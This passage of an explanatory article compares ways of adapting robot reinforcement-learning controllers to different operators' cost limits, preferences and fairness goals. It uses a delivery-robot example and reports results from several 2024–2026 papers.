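Suppose one operator allows an average cost of 2 and another allows 0.5, and both use the original three routes. The table compares two shared policies with a separate policy for each operator.

| Policy | Cost | Reward | Operator with limit 2 | Operator with limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, at the stricter limit | 0.5 | 5.5 | Loses 2.5 in reward | Gets its best policy |
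| Shared, at the average limit | 1.25 | 7.25 | Loses 0.75 in reward | Limit exceeded by 0.75 |
| Separate | 2 and 0.5 | 8 and 5.5 | Gets its best policy | Gets its best policy |

Averaging is a reasonable way to settle differing preferences, but it doesn't work for limits. At the average limit of 1.25, the robot takes A on one trip in 12 and B on the rest, which results in 2.5 times as many close passes as the stricter operator allows. If both limits are binding and the operators have to share a policy, they have to use the stricter limit, and the other operator loses 2.5 per trip.

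Separate policies avoid both losses but require more training and testing. Spoor and colleagues needed 23 core-hours per training run. At that rate, ten runs for each of 20 cities would take 4,600 core-hours. Engineers would also have to test all 20 policies and retest them after every software update.

Operators can also share policies. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) assigns each of *N* users to one of *K* policies, where *K* is at most *N*, and chooses the policies and assignments together to maximise a measure of overall welfare. If a third operator allowed a cost of 1.8, it could share a policy with the operator that allows 2. That policy would earn 7.8, so the more tolerant operator would lose only 0.2.

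With a conditioned policy, engineers only have to train one network, but they still have to test it at each operator's setting. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) warns that a policy may not respond to a preference it receives as an input. In tests on two humanoid control systems, changing one preference had less effect on the other objectives when engineers combined the objectives at a later stage of training.

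### Inferring a limit from comparisons

All of this assumes that operators can state their limits. An operator who can't may still be able to watch two trips and pick the safer one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a constraint from such comparisons and from labels marking each trip as safe or unsafe. Their method, PbCRL, trains a network to predict a cost *Ĉ* for each trip and sets the limit at zero, so safe trips should have a predicted cost of zero or less. It then uses the predicted cost to train a policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

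The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers trip 1 to trip 2 is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\big(\hat C_2-\hat C_1\big),$$

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The model learns the order of the trips well but can misjudge how much worse one is than another. This is a problem for an average limit. Suppose the limit is 2, nine trips have no close passes and one has 30. Measured from the limit, the true costs are −2 nine times and +28 once, and their average is +1, which is a violation. A model that predicted −2 and +5 would have every comparison and every safety label right, but its average would be −1.3, so the policy would seem safe.

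Li and colleagues correct for this with a dead zone. Training pushes the predicted cost of each unsafe trip above a margin δ instead of just above zero. They prove that this gives unsafe trips higher predicted costs than ordinary training does, but they don't prove that the predictions are accurate. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the policy's true cost was 28.1 with no dead zone, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2.

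PbCRL also adjusts δ while the policy trains, until the predicted share of unsafe trips matches the share in new labels. Matching that share doesn't determine the average cost either, since both sets of costs in the example have one unsafe trip in ten.

In the main tests, a program with access to the true costs answered 20,000 queries, 18,000 of them before policy training began. The table shows the true cost of the final policies on the three navigation tasks.

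| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | PbCRL | Standard comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

PbCRL earned nearly as much reward as a policy trained on the true cost in the goal and button tasks, and a third less in the pushing task. Without the 2,000 later queries, which covered the new policy's own behaviour, the cost on the goal task was 22.7, over the limit.

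The standard model's failure would have been hard to spot from its predictions. On the button task, it classified 82% of trips correctly, slightly more than PbCRL's 80%, but its policy exceeded the limit by 27%. So an operator has to check the policy's behaviour as well as the model's accuracy.

Li and colleagues assume that the feedback has no errors or inconsistencies, and pooling several operators' answers would break this assumption. If one operator allows two close passes per trip and another allows none, they will disagree about a trip with one. If that trip gets equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" labels, the best fit without a dead zone is a predicted cost of exactly zero, which puts the limit at 1, a value neither operator chose. The two could still share their comparisons, because they agree on which trips are worse, but each would need its own safety labels.

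### Correcting a frozen policy

Sometimes the operator can easily describe what is wrong with an action, even without knowing the right one. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, use feedback such as "more to the left" to adjust a frozen policy. A second network, φ, learns to predict the correction for each state and action. At run time the controller applies it repeatedly,

$$a_{k+1}=a_k+\phi(s,a_k),$$

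until the action stops changing or the controller reaches a maximum number of rounds.

They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that steered around obstacles. The original policy passed on the left 48% of the time and on the right 48%, with mixed behaviour in the remaining 4%. After about 500 corrections, it passed on the preferred side 96% of the time. Its success rate was 83%, compared with 80% before. Passing on the preferred side 96% of the time is good enough for a preference, but a rule that robots must always keep left would also need a filter.

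Errors arise because each correction moves the action further from the actions that received feedback. Schiavi and colleagues collect new feedback on the corrected actions and cap the total change. A test in an unfamiliar building showed that the cap prevents large mistakes but also large improvements.

| Controller in the new building | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 68% | 4% |
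| Learned corrections, up to 60° | 65% | 8% |
| Learned corrections, up to 180° | 61% | 21% |
| Path planner's corrections, up to 180° | 93% | 3% |

The path planner's results show that much better actions existed, but the network didn't learn to find them. For the delivery robot, this kind of feedback would suit an operator who wants it to keep further from shop doors. It would be less suitable for switching from route A to route B, which might require a sharp turn at the fork and different behaviour from then on.

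In most of these tests, a program gave the feedback. In a separate experiment, Schiavi and colleagues trained a new navigation policy. They gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes, choosing "already optimal", "clockwise" or "counterclockwise" each time.

### Fusing two policies

Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2024), in *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction*, use scores for whole trips. They take 2,000 trips from the original policy's training logs and score each by how often it did what the user wanted. A network divides each score among the actions in the trip, which gives a second policy that follows only the user's preference. The controller then combines the two:

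$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto\sqrt{\pi_{\text{task}}(a\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{pref}}(a\mid s)} .$$

This is the product of experts used for steering, with both policies weighted equally. The square root leaves the task policy unchanged if the two policies already agree.

A fixed combination can go badly wrong. In a small navigation task, the user wanted the agent to visit a certain region on its way to a target. The fused agent often kept returning to that region, and it reached the target in only 60% of episodes. Palattuparambil and colleagues therefore weaken the preference policy once the agent has done enough of what the user wanted. They control its influence with a temperature,

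$$T=\max\Big(T_{\min},\;\frac{T_{\max}}{1+e^{-(g-\eta)}}\Big),$$

where *g* is a running total of the inferred preference reward and η is a threshold. A high temperature makes the preference policy's choices nearly random, so the task policy decides. With this change, the agent reached the target every time and still visited the region.

In a simulated highway task, a car driven without regard to the user's preference spent about 11 of 50 steps in a lane the user disliked. The fused policy spent 0.2 to 0.4 steps there, depending on η, and its driving score stayed within about 2% of the original. Other settings had a larger effect than η. When the user liked one lane and disliked another, raising *T*<sub>max</sub> from 5 to 35 increased the time in the disliked lane from 0.9 steps to 5.3.

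The changing temperature makes this method unsuitable for constraints. A car that has avoided the disliked lane for a while builds up a high *g*, which weakens the preference and makes the car more likely to enter the lane. That is acceptable if the operator only prefers to avoid the lane, but not if the lane is closed.

In these tests, a program scored the trips without errors. Palattuparambil and colleagues expect real people to tire and to judge each trip partly by the ones they saw just before it. The researchers also found that performance fell with fewer scores. Their method doesn't adapt when the user's preferences change, and it works only with a limited set of discrete actions.

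### Sharing a controller fairly

When several parties share a controller, the operator needs a rule for weighing their interests. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, steer a frozen policy toward a welfare function, which turns the parties' separate returns into one number. They use the generalised Gini function,

$$W=\sum_i w_i\,u_{(i)},\qquad u_{(1)}\le u_{(2)}\le\dots,\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>0 ,$$

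where *u*<sub>(1)</sub> is the return of the worst-off party, *u*<sub>(2)</sub> that of the next, and so on. The worst-off party gets the largest weight.

Suppose the shops on the delivery robot's street receive the usual reward for each route, and the residents receive 4 minus the number of close passes.

| Route | Shops | Residents | Welfare, weights 1 and 0.5 | Welfare, weights 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
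| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | **6.5** | 3.7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 | **4.4** |

Whoever sets the weights therefore chooses between B and C. The units also matter, because if the residents' scores were twice as large, B would be the best single route with either set of weights. There is no natural way to compare a resident's close pass with a shop's faster delivery, so the operator has to decide how to weigh them before any algorithm runs. A welfare function also doesn't enforce limits. With weights of 1 and 0.5, it favours B, whose cost is 1, even if the residents had set a limit of 0.5.

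To steer the policy, Siddique and colleagues train a second network, a critic, on runs of the frozen policy with some random actions added. The critic estimates how much each action will add to welfare, and the controller uses that estimate to reweight the frozen policy's action probabilities, as in residual Q-learning. The critic also takes each party's running total as an input, because the best action depends on who is behind. With totals of 10 and 2, for example, one more unit adds more to welfare if it goes to the second party.

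Their stated goal is the welfare of the parties' average returns, but their theorem concerns the average welfare of individual episodes. Suppose a controller gives the shops 10 and the residents nothing one day, then reverses this the next. Each party's average return is 5, so with a weight of 1 on the lower return and 0.5 on the higher, the welfare of the averages is 7.5. But the welfare on each single day is only 5. An operator should decide which measure counts as fair, because a controller that is best for one may not be best for the other.

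With PPO, the method worked well in a simulation with two endangered species, where the steered policies produced the most equal populations. It helped much less in a simulation with four crops, where fairness meant harvesting all four.

| Policy | Total reward | Reward from the least-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 700 | 0.01 |
| Steered toward welfare | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained for welfare | 483 | 52 |

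Steering raised the total but harvested almost nothing from the worst-off crop. The frozen policy harvested little besides one crop, so the critic probably saw too few examples of the others to learn their value. Retraining with PPO gave a much fairer result but a lower total. Retraining wasn't reliable, however, because with two other training algorithms the policies trained for welfare also harvested almost nothing from the worst-off crop.

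The method also requires measuring each party's reward separately while the controller runs. The robot's operator can record delivery times for the shops, but would need some way to count close passes for the residents.

### Keeping requirements in an editable file

Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, propose storing each operator's requirements outside the policy, in a form that people can read and change. The specification is a knowledge graph, a database of objects and the relations between them, and it has three parts:

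- Applicability rules describe when an action makes sense, such as using a ramp only if the robot fits on it.
- Hard constraints forbid actions, and a filter enforces them at every step.
- Soft preferences add a cost to some of the permitted actions, such as noisy ones at night.

When an operator edits a hard constraint, the set of permitted actions changes at the next step. Editing a preference changes the reward immediately, but the policy may need limited fine-tuning to follow the new reward. A record of the edits would show who asked for each change. Engineers could use one policy for several sites and give each site its own file.

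Khandelwal and colleagues argue for this design but report no experiments, and the closest evidence is BCOOLER's configuration file. They also list several unsolved problems, the most serious of which is grounding, or connecting the words in the file to what the controller can measure. A rule against stopping near school gates does nothing if the robot's map doesn't show the gates. It is also unclear how to turn complaints or corrections into edits, or how to guarantee that the policy still works well after an edit.

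Their hard constraints can depend only on the current state, the proposed action and the file. A cap on each trip therefore needs a running count again, and an average limit can't be expressed this way. An edit can also leave the robot safe but useless, as the filter did at the end of route A.

### What customisation costs

Reuse can save a training run, but training is often a small part of the work. Collecting Schiavi and colleagues' 500 corrections took roughly 40 minutes, about as long as training Chehade and colleagues' constrained policy from scratch. At that pace, answering PbCRL's 20,000 queries would take 27 hours. It would probably take longer, since each query requires comparing two trips instead of judging one action. A whole PbCRL run took about five hours of computing.

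Retraining needs the same information. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train a policy directly from comparisons of how well the robot did its task and from separate safety labels, without first learning a reward or a cost. This removes two sources of error, but people still have to supply the comparisons and labels. Unlike most work on learning people's wishes, theirs includes tests with feedback from real people, on simulated driving tasks. In those tests, their method completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than one that first learned a reward and a cost.

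Experience from one operator can reduce the work for the next, but only if engineers keep each operator's preferences separate. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that a single learned reward merges everyone's preferences, and that some methods for separating them require each new user to label a set of examples. Fine-tuning with PREFINE needed only 120 labelled episodes, though the labels came from recorded costs.

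Neither reusing a controller nor retraining it resolves disagreements about what it should do. If shops and residents disagree about the weights in a welfare function, they will still disagree about them regardless of whether engineers use the function to steer a frozen policy or to train a new one.

Checking is also mostly the same. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of trips break a hard limit, an operator needs about 300 trips in a row without a violation. For 20 operators, that is 6,000 trips, or 2,000 hours of driving at 20 minutes each. A sufficiently accurate simulator can run many of these trips faster than real time. A small correction to a frozen policy may need fewer tests than a retrained policy, but only if engineers can show that it affects only the intended situations.

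Reuse takes the least work when the operator can state a limit on something the controller measures, as with BCOOLER's temperature limits, because nobody has to collect comparisons. When operators can't say what they want, reuse still avoids another training run, but it requires the 27 hours of questions and the 300 test trips.
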